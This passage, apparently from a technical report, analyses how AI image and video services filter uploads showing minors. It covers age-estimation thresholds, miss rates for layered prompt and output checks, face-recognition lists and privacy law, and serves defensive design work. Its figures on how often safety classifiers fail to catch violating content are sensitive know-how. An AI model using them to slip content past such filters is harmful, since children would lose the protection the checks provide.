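Errors can also persist across photos of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took between the ages of 20 and 43. The six algorithms in the first edition almost always overestimated his age, by around five years, and the error often lasted for the whole period. With the same error, the algorithms would estimate a 17-year-old's age at about 22 in photo after photo. A threshold of 18 would hardly ever protect her, even if the system averaged several photos, but a threshold of 25 usually would.

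A provider should therefore choose its threshold using measured miss rates. The table gives some from NIST's August 2025 results on application photos.

| Developer | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults stopped at 25 | Adults stopped at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Incode (2023) | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
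| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |

The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so a service popular with students would stop far more of its users. The software has improved since the original 2024 report, in which the six algorithms needed thresholds between 29 and 33 to pass fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds. Idemia's and Regula's newer algorithms need a threshold of only 28.

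NIST's report averages the miss rates for minors of different ages into a summary figure called "ineffectiveness", which readers should treat with caution. According to the text, the average gives less weight to younger children because they are less likely to try to get past an age check. The published values fit the opposite weighting, in which a 14-year-old counts about twenty times as much as a 17-year-old. For example, the published figure for Regula's algorithm is 0.3% at a threshold of 25, but the weights in the text would give about 1.9%. Neither weighting suits a photo service, because the child in the photo is not trying to get past an age check. The provider should weight the rates by the ages of the minors in the photos it receives.

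### Choosing the margin

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) compares two ways to set a margin. The first finds the smallest margin that keeps the rate of wrongly accepted claims at or below 1% on a set of test photos. The second sets the margin at a tenth of the threshold, which is 1.8 years for a threshold of 18. The first method adapts to the software's actual errors, but it can look better than it is if it is tested on the same photos used to choose the margin, as the paper acknowledges was done in this study. A provider therefore needs a second set of photos to confirm its choice.

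Raising the threshold by a fixed tenth, from 18 to 19.8, is not enough for a photo filter. The study's software had an average error of 2.07 years at the threshold of 18. Even on the optimistic assumption that errors follow a bell curve, software that accurate would pass about one in seven 17-year-olds at a threshold of 19.8.

A margin can also vary from photo to photo. Some networks estimate both a person's age and the uncertainty of that estimate, so the provider can require, for example, a 96% probability that the person is an adult. The estimated age then has to reach 21.5 years for a sharp portrait with a standard deviation of 2 years, and 26.8 years for a blurred face with a standard deviation of 5 years. This lets some adults with clear photos pass who would otherwise be stopped, but only if the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

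*Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) tested this approach on photos of the backs of hands. Its strictest setting, roughly equivalent to a threshold of 31, let no minors through in the test but also stopped 63% of adults, including nearly all those under 40. Hands probably give weaker evidence of age than faces, so a face-based filter should do better. But a varying margin does not remove the trade-off between stopping minors and letting adults through.

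### How many refusals are mistakes

The threshold sets the filter's error rates, but the number of mistakes also depends on the share of uploads that show minors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 uploads show minors and the filter performs like OpenAI's 2024 Sora classifier, which caught 97.9% of minors and wrongly flagged 2.6% of adults. It would catch about 49 minors, miss one and refuse about 25 adults, so about a third of its 74 refusals would be mistakes. If only 5 of 1,000 uploads showed minors, more than four in five refusals would be mistakes.

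The base rate also affects how many more adults a higher threshold refuses for each miss it prevents. If the 50 minors are all 17 and the provider uses Regula's algorithm, moving the threshold from 25 to 28 would prevent about one miss and refuse about 61 more adults. That is worthwhile only if the provider considers a miss at least 61 times as bad as a false refusal. The change would prevent fewer misses if some of the minors were younger, because the algorithm already catches nearly all 14-year-olds at a threshold of 25.

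By the same reasoning, if a miss is R times as bad as a false refusal, the provider should refuse a single photo whenever the probability that it shows a minor exceeds 1/(R + 1), which is about 2% for R = 50. This probability depends on the service as well as the face. An estimate of 21 is equally far from 17 and 25, so in the bell-curve model it doesn't favour either age. But the person is more likely to be 17 on a site for school yearbooks and 25 on a site for business portraits.

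R is hard to quantify because it compares a teenager's humiliation with an adult's annoyance. But any threshold implies a value for R, and a provider that works it out can at least debate the comparison openly. R should be larger for riskier features, so a provider might reasonably demand stronger evidence of adulthood for a lifelike video than for a watercolour.

### Handling an uncertain age

A provider can use two thresholds, for example refusing photos with an estimated age below 18, accepting those at 25 or above, and treating the rest as uncertain. Under Challenge 25, the adults "stopped" in NIST's results could still prove their age after a delay, but a photo service without a further check turns them away.

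**Refusing** uncertain photos is the simplest choice and requires no more personal data. Young adults bear most of the cost.

**Restricting the output** lets those adults use part of the service. The provider might accept a photo of someone whose age is uncertain but offer only a few harmless edits, or apply stricter limits on sexual and violent content. OpenAI took the second approach in March 2026, when Sora accepted photos of young-looking people under tighter moderation. However, a 17-year-old whom the software estimates to be 21 still appears in a generated picture. A provider that promises to refuse every real minor would break that promise whenever this happened, so the option suits a provider whose rule already allows harmless edits of minors' photos.

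**Asking for other evidence of age**, such as an identity document, can be much more accurate than estimating age, but it excludes adults who have no documents. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance from age estimation as only low to medium. It finds estimation more inclusive than verification, though estimation can still be unfair to people because of their gender, skin colour or facial deformity.

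Documents have a further weakness, because the user may not be the person in the photo. A 40-year-old can prove her own age, but that doesn't establish the age of the girl standing next to her. The provider would also have to match the document to the face. Some pictures show no real person, so there is no document to check. In *Veo 3.1 blocking images of our own AI avatar*, kimo_sabe describes Google's video model blocking several pictures of an adult-looking AI character under its "Child" code.

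**Asking a member of staff** to check can correct an obvious error, such as a flagged photo of a 50-year-old, but staff often cannot tell 17 from 19 either. In the study of national identity systems, an operator reviews the flagged cases, but the system also has the person's declared age. A reviewer at a photo service may have only the face. Review also means that another stranger looks at the photo.

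The best choice depends largely on whether the person in the photo is present. Someone who enrols their own likeness can prove their age once and use the service many times, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence. When a user uploads a photo of someone else, the service often can't ask that person, so it can only refuse or restrict the output.

### Which adults bear the false refusals

Age is the main factor, but two adults of the same age can have very different chances of a refusal. Hanaoka and colleagues report how often each algorithm estimates that a person is 25 or older. On border photos, an Innovatrics algorithm did so for 99% of 30-year-old men born in East Africa but only 67% of 30-year-old women born in East Asia. With a threshold of 25, a third of those women would have to prove their age or lose access. Neurotechnology's first algorithm put only about half of the East Asian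 women at 25 or older.

The gaps in misses are the reverse of these. The same Innovatrics algorithm missed far more 17-year-old girls born in East Africa than in East Asia, so its errors left the East African girls less protected and led to more refusals for East Asian women. Moving a single threshold helps one group but harms the other.

A separate threshold for each group could even out the results, but the provider would first have to infer the person's sex and ethnicity from their face. That inference would add its own errors and be much more intrusive. Choosing an algorithm with smaller gaps between groups is better, provided it is also accurate. Jumio's algorithm passed at least 95% of 30-year-olds in all twelve groups on application photos, but it also passed 11.5% of 17-year-olds.

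Hanaoka and colleagues count refusals of all adults equally, because the buffer exists only to make up for imperfect software. They reject the argument that refusals of 18-to-24-year-olds should be discounted because anyone younger than the threshold should expect a check. Their approach seems right, since a 20-year-old is as entitled to the service as a 50-year-old.

### Where to place the checks

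Age estimation examines only a face, but a provider can also check the instructions in a request and the picture that results. The provider can start with the check that takes the least compute.

The provider can check the prompt before it generates an image. The prompt describes what the user wants to happen, and it may also contain an age, a relationship such as "my niece" or the name of a famous child. None of this is visible in a portrait. But many prompts do not mention age, and users who volunteer that a photo shows their six-year-old are probably honest parents. If the provider relied on this check alone, it would refuse many of these parents and miss requests from people with more to hide.

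Checking the uploaded image lets the provider examine the face before the model has changed it. It is also the provider's best chance to establish that the output will be based on a photo of a real person, which may be impossible to tell from the output itself. For Sora, OpenAI compared uploads with known CSAM and set stricter limits on sexual content for uploaded images than for text prompts. A provider can't tell from the upload alone what the user plans to do with it.

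Checking the photo and the prompt separately can miss a request to show a real person as a child. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a 25-year-old woman and asks the tool to make her look 15 years younger. The photo passes an age check because it shows an adult, and the prompt could pass because the same words would be harmless with a photo of a 60-year-old actor. The provider can catch the request by estimating the age in the photo, applying the requested change and comparing the resulting age with its threshold.

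A rule that covers only people who are under 18, now or in the photo, would not forbid a request to show this woman as a ten-year-old. The provider should extend the rule to anyone the output makes look under 18. The picture may closely resemble her at that age, so it carries many of the same risks as an edited childhood photo.

In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the prompt and uploaded images to look for malicious edits. It also screens prompts with a language model before generation, whereas for Images 2.0 it had described using safety classifiers. A reasoning model then checks the inputs again, and then the finished picture. Sora's filters in 2024 already used a language model to check the uploads, prompt and output together. OpenAI has not published a separate result for the new stage, and the fall in unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 to 2.5 was not statistically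 significant.

An image model may make an adult look younger than the user asked, add an unrequested child to the background, or reproduce a famous child's face from a name that the prompt check missed. Only a check on the finished picture can catch these results. The provider can also compare a person's apparent age in the uploaded photo and the generated picture, and withhold the picture if a woman who looked 30 now looks 15.

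This check has to finish before the user sees anything. It is also the last resort, because the provider has already made the picture by then. If the picture is CSAM, blocking it protects the child from its spread, but the provider has still created it.

**Sampled video frames.** A child may appear for only one second in a video that otherwise shows an adult. Checking every frame would take a lot of computation, so OpenAI's output classifiers for Sora scanned two frames per second and blocked the whole video if they found it unsafe. They scanned about 40 frames of a 20-second video, the longest that Sora then allowed. A face that appears for less than half a second can fall between two samples, so a provider may want to add a sample whenever the scene changes.

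Estimated age also varies from frame to frame. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a 60-second phone video of one man. The estimates varied considerably even while he sat almost still, and more when he talked, smiled and frowned. If a filter refuses a video whenever any frame falls below the threshold, these fluctuations will cause many false refusals. For example, if each of 40 frames had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the filter would refuse 55% of videos of adults. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames produce similar errors.

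A better method is to follow each person through the video and average the age estimates for that person. If the provider averaged across people, a father's age could hide his daughter's. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations, but it does not correct a lasting error like the one in Kalina's portraits.

Video gives the provider more time to run checks. Sora took several seconds to generate a video, and OpenAI used that time for slower, more precise checks without making users wait longer.

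### How much a second layer adds

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how the prompt layer and the image layer performed on the same pictures. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader found that 685 of them violated policy. OpenAI then measured how many of those 685 each layer would have stopped. The test covered all policy categories, including violence and sexual content, and gave no separate result for minors.

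| Layer | Standard mode, 685 violations | Thinking mode, 464 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |

Adding the prompt layer was clearly worthwhile. In standard mode, it caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image layer missed. Together, the layers caught slightly fewer than they would have if their failures were independent. In that case, both would have missed 2.9% of the violations (12.7% × 22.8%), for a combined catch rate of 97.1%, and about 20 violating pictures would have got through instead of 27.

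The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those it missed. This suggests that some cases were hard for both, but the image layer missed only 87 pictures, so chance could account for much of the difference. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before making a picture, the result was close to what independent layers would achieve. The layers had lower catch rates in that mode, probably partly because the model had already turned many harmful requests into safe pictures.

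An earlier test of Sora suggests more overlap between what the input and output checks miss. Of roughly 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, OpenAI reported that the input checks stopped 97.25% and the whole system, including the output checks, stopped 97.59%. The output checks therefore caught about one of the requests that the input checks missed and let most of them through. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate how many requests get through.

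Layers often fail together because they share a weakness. Developers may train them on similar examples or give them the same written policy, so they will all mishandle a case that the examples or policy leave out. Some cases, such as an insult that only classmates would understand, are also hard for any layer.

The overlap is likely to be greater for minors than in OpenAI's test, because personalisation copies the face. A 17-year-old who looks 22 in the upload will usually look about 22 in the output. A provider might run the same age estimator at both stages and miss 10% of minors each time. If those failures were independent, only 1% of minors would get past both checks, but the true figure could be close to 10%. A second estimator from another developer may help, but it will still often miss teenagers who look adult to everyone.

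Evidence that does not depend on facial proportions, such as a school uniform or a prompt that mentions homework, should help more. Many requests will lack these clues, and the clues can mislead, since a person photographed in a classroom may be a teacher. They should increase caution about a borderline face but should not trigger a refusal by themselves.

Each additional layer also wrongly refuses some adults. If three layers each wrongly refused 2% of adults, and their mistakes were independent, together they would refuse nearly 6%. OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 do not measure false refusals, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to produce a forbidden picture. A provider that adds a layer should test it on the requests that the existing layers let through, and measure how many more minors it catches and how many more adults it refuses.

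## What face recognition can add to the filter

A second age estimator will often miss the same 17-year-old as the first, because both go by how old she looks. If a provider already holds a photo of her and knows she is 17, face-matching software can compare that photo with an upload and recognise her even if she looks 25. This works only for children whose photos the provider holds, which excludes most children. A provider also doesn't need to identify anyone to apply a rule against all photos of minors.

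### Three separate questions

When a user uploads a photo of a girl in a school play, the provider might want to know whether the picture shows a real person, how old she is, and who she is. If the provider refuses to personalise content to any real minor, it needs only the first two answers. If software classifies the picture as a photo of a real person and estimates her age as 12, the provider can refuse without knowing her name. It needs to identify her only if its rule depends on who she is, for example if a teenager may use her own face but not a classmate's.

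Face recognition software also works differently from an age estimator, which takes one photo and outputs a number. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study, explain that recognition algorithms have no built-in representation of a particular person. They compare two photos and output a measure of similarity, so they cannot identify the girl in the play unless someone has already supplied a labelled photo of her.

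*Position* (2026), which argues that age-estimation models do not process biometric data, describes a way to test whether age estimation is separate from face recognition. The tester takes the numbers an age estimator computes from each face and tries to match people with them. If those numbers contain no information about identity, the tester can avoid false matches only by also rejecting nearly every pair of images that show the same person. A provider that tells users it estimates their age without recognising them could run this test on its own software.

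### How a matcher compares two faces

As in age estimation, software finds the face, crops it and lines it up. A neural network then converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers. MagFace, a network that researchers have used on children's faces, takes an image of 112 by 112 pixels and outputs 512 numbers. Developers train these networks on labelled photos until two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people do not. They can then produce useful templates for people who were not in the training photos.

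The software next compares two templates and outputs a similarity score. Each developer uses its own scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the scores for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's 2024 algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72 and Paravision's 2025 algorithm scored it 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. A 2014 NEC algorithm scored the pair 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match the photos.

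The system's owner sets a cut-off score, and any pair of photos that scores at or above it counts as a match. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the cut-off, and a false non-match occurs when two photos of the same person score below it. Raising the cut-off reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Both errors are rare for good photos. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) applied four commercial algorithms to photos of the quality used for official enrolment. Even at the strictest of four cut-offs, which allowed one false match per million comparisons, they missed at most 1% of pairs showing the same person. Accuracy falls when the face is turned, blurred or badly lit. Grother shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against the wrong person, so a small face at the edge of a wedding photo can cause false matches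 as well as misses.

Accuracy figures from public test sets may be too high because some people in the sets also appear in the data used to train a matcher. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) examined IJB-C, a widely used set, for this overlap. An estimated 9.9% remained after a published procedure had removed the known overlaps. The paper concludes that such overlap can make accuracy at strict cut-offs look about ten times better than it is. NIST's unreleased test photos avoid much of this problem.

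The same paper found that blank or badly blurred training images resembled many faces. Thirty training records accounted for 184 of the suspected overlaps. A provider that keeps a list of faces should reject such images when people enrol, because one bad photo could block many strangers.

### How false matches multiply with the length of a list

A one-to-one comparison gives the software a single chance to make a false match. A search against a list gives it one chance per face. If the false match rate for one comparison is f and the list has N faces, the probability that a search for someone who is not on the list returns at least one false match is

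1 − (1 − f)^N

At one false match per million comparisons, a search against a list of 100,000 faces has a probability of 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5%, of returning at least one false match. The table also shows a false match rate ten times higher.

| Faces on the list | One false match per million comparisons | One per 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% of searches | 0.001% of searches |
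| 500 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats, with one false match per million comparisons. The casino should expect about five false alarms a day, which staff could handle. At the same false match rate, an image service that checks a million uploads a day against a list of 100,000 children would have about 95,000 false alarms a day. If 100 of those uploads showed a listed child and the software found 95 of them, only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

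The usual way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter cut-off for a match. At one false match per 100 million comparisons, the service would have about 1,000 false alarms a day, but it would also miss more of the children on its list. Some search algorithms don't follow the formula and keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows, so a provider has to measure the rate on a list of the size it plans to use.

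The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to cause a false match. Grother works through another list of 100,000, in which 20,000 people belong to a group with one false match per 100,000 comparisons and 80,000 belong to a group with one per 10 million. False matches occur only between members of the same group. About 20% of searches for people from the smaller group return a false match, compared with 0.8% for the larger one. Even when the overall rate is low, one community's family photos could trigger most of the false alarms.

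### Accuracy on children's faces

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million official photos of 8.49 million people. They found more false matches among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults, with the largest effect in the youngest and oldest people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

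That study is seven years old, and NIST's newer results give limited information about children. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* publishes current results for each algorithm, but its summary column on age compares people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35. The youngest group in Grother's 2026 charts covers ages 13 to 20, so it combines minors with young adults and leaves out children under 13.

Face recognition can falsely match people in some groups far more often than in others. A 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, compared with one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. At the higher rate, searching for a young Kenyan woman on a list of just 100 other people would return a false match about 39% of the time. NIST says list searches magnify such differences when the affected group makes up both the list and the people searched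 for, as would happen if photos of children were checked against a list of protected children.

Apple gives a similar warning about Face ID, which unlocks a phone by matching its owner's face. The company puts the chance of a false match at about one in a million, but says it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

Children's growth causes the opposite error. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) used photos of children, mostly aged 4 to 14, taken at school about every six months for three years. They set aside a fifth of the children for testing. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

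| Version of MagFace | Photos 6 months apart | Photos 36 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Fine-tuned on real photos of children | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Fine-tuned on real and generated photos | 0.07% | 0.98% |

The unmodified version's error roughly doubled over three years but was still low. A provider could limit the increase by asking families for a new photo every year. The large improvement from generated photos needs confirmation. Hossain and Schuckers attribute it to pictures that preserved the children's identities, yet they had discarded the pictures that most resembled real children.

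Errors would be more frequent in a search against a list of children. An equal error rate of 1.18% means more than one false match per hundred comparisons of different children, so a search against 100 children would return a false match about 70% of the time. A stricter cut-off would prevent most false matches but miss more genuine ones. The full collection has only 330 children and 3,831 photos. A fifth of it would give fewer than 300,000 pairs of photos of different children, too few to measure a false-match rate of one in a million. The photographers also used a good camera, steady lighting and front-facing poses, which most family snapshots lack.

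The youngest children are probably the hardest to recognise. In *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024), Singh used the same collection over eight years and found that accuracy fell most for children aged 3 to 5 and least for those aged 5.5 to 7. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), which followed children aged 0 to 3 for about two years, notes that they also cry, move or sleep while someone tries to photograph them.

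Other benchmarks of young faces are also small, whereas NIST tests adults on millions of photos. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) introduced a set of 919 children aged 2 to 18, with about four photos of each child taken over an average of 4.2 years. The largest set of children that Hossain and Schuckers list has 7,473 subjects. Kireev and colleagues report that another set, YLFW, has about 10,000 photos of young faces.

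### Confirming that the user is the person in the photo

A service could ask the user for a live selfie and compare it with the upload. This compares only two faces, so the risk of a false match does not grow as it would in a search of many faces. The NIST and FIDO requirements cited in *Position* allow at most one false match per 10,000 comparisons, which would stop nearly all strangers. The check would be less reliable against a sibling, who may look similar and have easy access to the photo. It must also confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, because anyone could hold up a photo of the child from social media.

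Sora's cameo feature, later renamed characters, served the same purpose. OpenAI let enrolled people withdraw permission at any time, but neither its system card nor its later safety guide explains whether Sora compared face templates to enforce their choices.

Enrolment also let OpenAI know when a video showed a real person and apply tighter filters. In its tests, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos in the adult nudity category that used someone's likeness, and 96.0% of those that did not. They were also slightly less likely to block a harmless video if it used a likeness. OpenAI gave no equivalent figures for teenagers' likenesses.

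A selfie check, which compares the user's face with the one in the uploaded photo, would stop most strangers from using a child's photo, but it does not establish age. A 15-year-old who uploads her own photo will pass, so a provider that refuses all minors would still need evidence of her age. A provider that admits teenagers could use the check to stop classmates from uploading each other's photos. The check also rejects any parent who uploads a photo of their child, because the faces don't match.

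Face recognition would be least reliable for adults who want to use their own childhood photos, like the women in the documentary that Veo blocked. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm was used to search for travellers among 1.6 million people. It missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the earlier photo was taken at age 13 to 15 and the later one ten years afterwards. Some other algorithms did much better. Comparing one photo with another is easier than that search, but many of these women's photos would be several decades apart, so a signed release would be better evidence.

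### Checking uploads against a list of protected people

A provider could also keep a list of people who do not want anyone to personalise images to them, and refuse any upload that matches a face on the list. Parents could enrol their children, and a teenager whom classmates had already targeted could enrol herself.

The closest working system is YouTube's likeness detection, which looks for altered or AI-generated videos of people who have signed up. They provide a government identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. The software then searches each newly uploaded video once for their faces. They review any matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video, though YouTube may keep parody or satire online. The software also finds genuine footage, because a face match cannot show whether AI made the video.

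YouTube launched its likeness detection tool in October 2025 for well-known creators and later opened it to all channel owners over 18, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. Under-18s cannot enrol, so a mother who runs a family channel can protect her own face but not her son's, even if he appears beside her. The software still scans children's faces in other people's videos while it looks for enrolled adults, though YouTube says it discards the data at once if there is no match.

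The tool also finds a video only after someone has made it and uploaded it to YouTube, which is too late for a refusal, and it cannot find one that a pupil shares in a group chat. An image service could run the same kind of search before generating anything, which would protect an enrolled child wherever the result might have been shared. But this would work only on that service, unless several providers shared a list of enrolled children.

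A false match would do limited harm if it only led to a refusal, but it could do much more if staff treated it as evidence of wrongdoing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront innocent customers and, in one case, to search an 11-year-old girl.

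Human review can remove some false matches, but *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found that reviewers' ability to spot them varies with the algorithm and cut-off. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, while people may do better with faces they know well. A parent is therefore a better judge of a possible match than a moderator. But a provider could not routinely ask parents to check matches, because sending them a stranger's upload would expose whoever is really in it.

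### Recognising famous minors

A list of famous people can be much shorter, and the provider can compile it from published photos without asking anyone to enrol. With 2,000 faces on the list and one false match per million comparisons, about one search in 500 would return a false match. The provider can check finished pictures as well as uploads, which helps when a model draws a famous child from a name alone.

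Veo's "Celebrity" filter for prominent people may use face recognition, but Google Cloud's documentation does not specify whether it identifies them by face, name or both. The documentation also sets no age limit for the category. A ten-year-old actor should trigger the "Child" filter anyway, so face recognition would help most with a famous 17-year-old who looks 25.

Face recognition software can struggle to match photos of a child taken years apart, even if the child is famous. *Finding Missing Children* (2019) cites earlier tests on such photos of child celebrities, in which commercial matchers ranked the right person first in only 44% to 78% of searches. Today's software is much better, but the result is still a reason to keep the photos on the list up to date. This is easier for child actors than for other children, because new photos of them appear with every film.

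The table shows which of these systems admit minors.

| System | How it uses a likeness | Minors | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora characters, closed April 2026 | People enrol and control their own likeness | Teenagers admitted, under-13s excluded | Before generation |
| YouTube likeness detection | Finds enrolled people's faces in new uploads | Cannot enrol | After someone uploads the video |
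| Google Veo's "Celebrity" filter | Blocks prominent people, with no enrolment | No published age limit | When a customer requests a video |

### Checking whether the output still resembles the upload

The provider's remaining use for face recognition is to compare the face in a generated picture with the face in the upload, which requires no list or names. If the service promised to replace a real child with an invented one, a high similarity score would show that it had failed and should withhold the picture. The same comparison could show whether a supposedly small edit had turned the person into someone else.

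Hossain and Schuckers used this method while preparing their training data. They trained a generator on photos of real children and produced many more faces than they needed. They then used a commercial face matcher to compare the generated faces with the real photos, and discarded any that were too similar. After also checking for distorted faces, they kept 3,500.

A provider should choose a lower cut-off here than it would for confirming someone's identity. A cut-off that allows one false match per million is meant to avoid confusing two people, so a picture can score below it and still remind a whole class of one pupil. If the cut-off is too low, the service only has to generate another invented child.

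A low score does not prove that nobody will recognise the child, because the picture might still show her birthmark or the name on her football shirt. Matchers trained on photographs may also give unreliable scores for cartoons, and a large change in apparent age can lower the score even when the likeness is good.

### When matching is worth adding

The case for a list is strong for an individual teenager. The age filter in the earlier bell-curve example let through 40% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 18. If a 17-year-old is on a list and a matcher recognises her in 95% of uploads, the chance that an upload of her passes both checks falls to 2%, assuming the errors are independent. The benefit is greater for a teenager whom age estimators always take for an adult.

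Face recognition adds little protection for children in general. Suppose 10,000 uploads show minors, the age filter misses 1,000 of them, and one child in 50 is on the list. About 20 of the missed photos show a listed child, and the matcher finds 19, so the overall miss rate falls from 10% to 9.81%. A small improvement in the age estimator would protect more children without anyone having to enrol.

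Enrolment is also likely to be uneven, because the list can help only children whose parents know about it and trust the company enough to use it. The list would be sensitive, since it would hold the faces of children whom someone had reason to protect.

A short list limited to children at particular risk avoids much of the problem with false matches. With 1,000 faces on the list, a million daily uploads and one false match per million comparisons, a provider would wrongly refuse about 1,000 uploads a day. It can search fewer uploads, because it already refuses photos of people who look under 18 and can skip photos of people who are clearly middle-aged. If a quarter of uploads remain, it would wrongly refuse about 250 a day. If false matches were ten times as common among young faces, it would wrongly refuse about 2,500, which is still only one in 400 of all uploads.

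Some of these mistakes would do no harm under a rule that refuses all minors. A listed girl's identical twin will probably match her photo, but the twin is the same age, so the provider should refuse the twin's photo too. Adults just over 18 who resemble someone on the list are the most likely to be wrongly refused, and they already get most of the age filter's false refusals.

The user should see the same message after a match as after an age refusal, whatever else the provider does. If the message revealed that a face was on a protected list, a stranger could upload a girl's photo to find out whether her family had enrolled her.

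## What the filters cost in privacy

An age filter can estimate a child's age and delete everything it computed within seconds. A list of protected children works only if someone keeps their face templates for years, and the provider must also compute a template of every other face it checks against the list. Privacy law is also much stricter about software that recognises people than about software that estimates their age, although courts and regulators still disagree about several designs in between.

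### One photo in four designs

Suppose a father uploads a photo of his daughter, a school friend and a 22-year-old aunt at the daughter's ninth birthday party, and asks for a watercolour of it. With any filter design, the provider receives the photo, because a hosted model needs it to make the picture, and may keep it in the father's account history. The table shows what each design adds to this.

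| Design | Computed | Stored, and for how long | Shared with | Open to theft or legal demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check that keeps nothing | Features and an estimated age for each face | Nothing after the decision | Nobody, if the provider runs the software itself | Nothing beyond the photo |
| Age check with logs | The same | Estimates, decisions and account identifiers, for as long as the provider chooses | Staff and any outside vendor | Which accounts uploaded children's photos, and when |
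| Match against a list | A template of each face | Listed children's templates until they turn 18 or leave; other templates only during the search | Whoever runs the list | Listed children's templates and their parents' contact details |
| Verified consent with an identity document | The father's identity, and usually a comparison of his selfie with his document | Proof of consent while the picture is in use; document images until the check ends, or much longer | An identity-checking company | Names, birth dates, documents and the link between parent and child |

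Logs become a privacy risk as they accumulate, though they seem harmless compared with passports. OpenAI advises companies that use its models to link every upload to a user and to send OpenAI a stable identifier for that user, hashing any email address or username first. A provider can then notice when one account keeps asking for degrading pictures of the same girl. But if the log also records age estimates, after a year it becomes a list of accounts with photos of young children.

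Identity checks can leave far more data behind. According to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, found that Yoti kept the face templates of Digital ID app users while their accounts were active, or for three years after their last activity. Yoti also kept location data for five years and could keep images of fraudulent documents for two. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a vendor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the vendor had used to review appeals about age.

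A court can demand only the records a provider holds, but it can also order the provider not to delete them. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A filter that never records anything is therefore safer for users' privacy than one whose records are meant to be deleted after 30 days.

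### European law on faces and ages

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, forbids processing certain sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, unless a listed exception applies. Britain has kept much the same text. Under the *Biometric data guidance* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, a face template falls into this category only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to recognise the person it belongs to. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the regulator's explanation that this involves "comparing that data with other biometric data that you hold". Checking a face against a list of children clearly qualifies. Comparing the father's selfie with his passport also qualifies, because the regulator treats one-to-one checks as recognition too.

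A filter that deletes data quickly is still subject to data protection law. The ICO considers data processed even if they exist for only a fraction of a second, although it accepts that brief processing helps a company show that it collects no more than it needs.

The legal status of age estimation is less settled. Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech* reports that in 2021 Yoti rejected the British regulator's view of its estimator and said the software created no biometric facial geometry. PPC Land reports that Yoti and the regulator later agreed that estimating age without identifying anyone is not biometric processing. The regulator's 2024 guidance doesn't confirm this, because it doesn't cover systems that only classify people. Biometric Update's *Age estimation gets OK from Spanish regulator as part of cumulative approach* reports that Spain's AEPD has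 said age estimation can probably serve as one step in an age check, but probably not as the only safeguard. Even if Article 9 does not apply, the girl's photo is still personal data, and the provider needs a lawful reason to analyse it.

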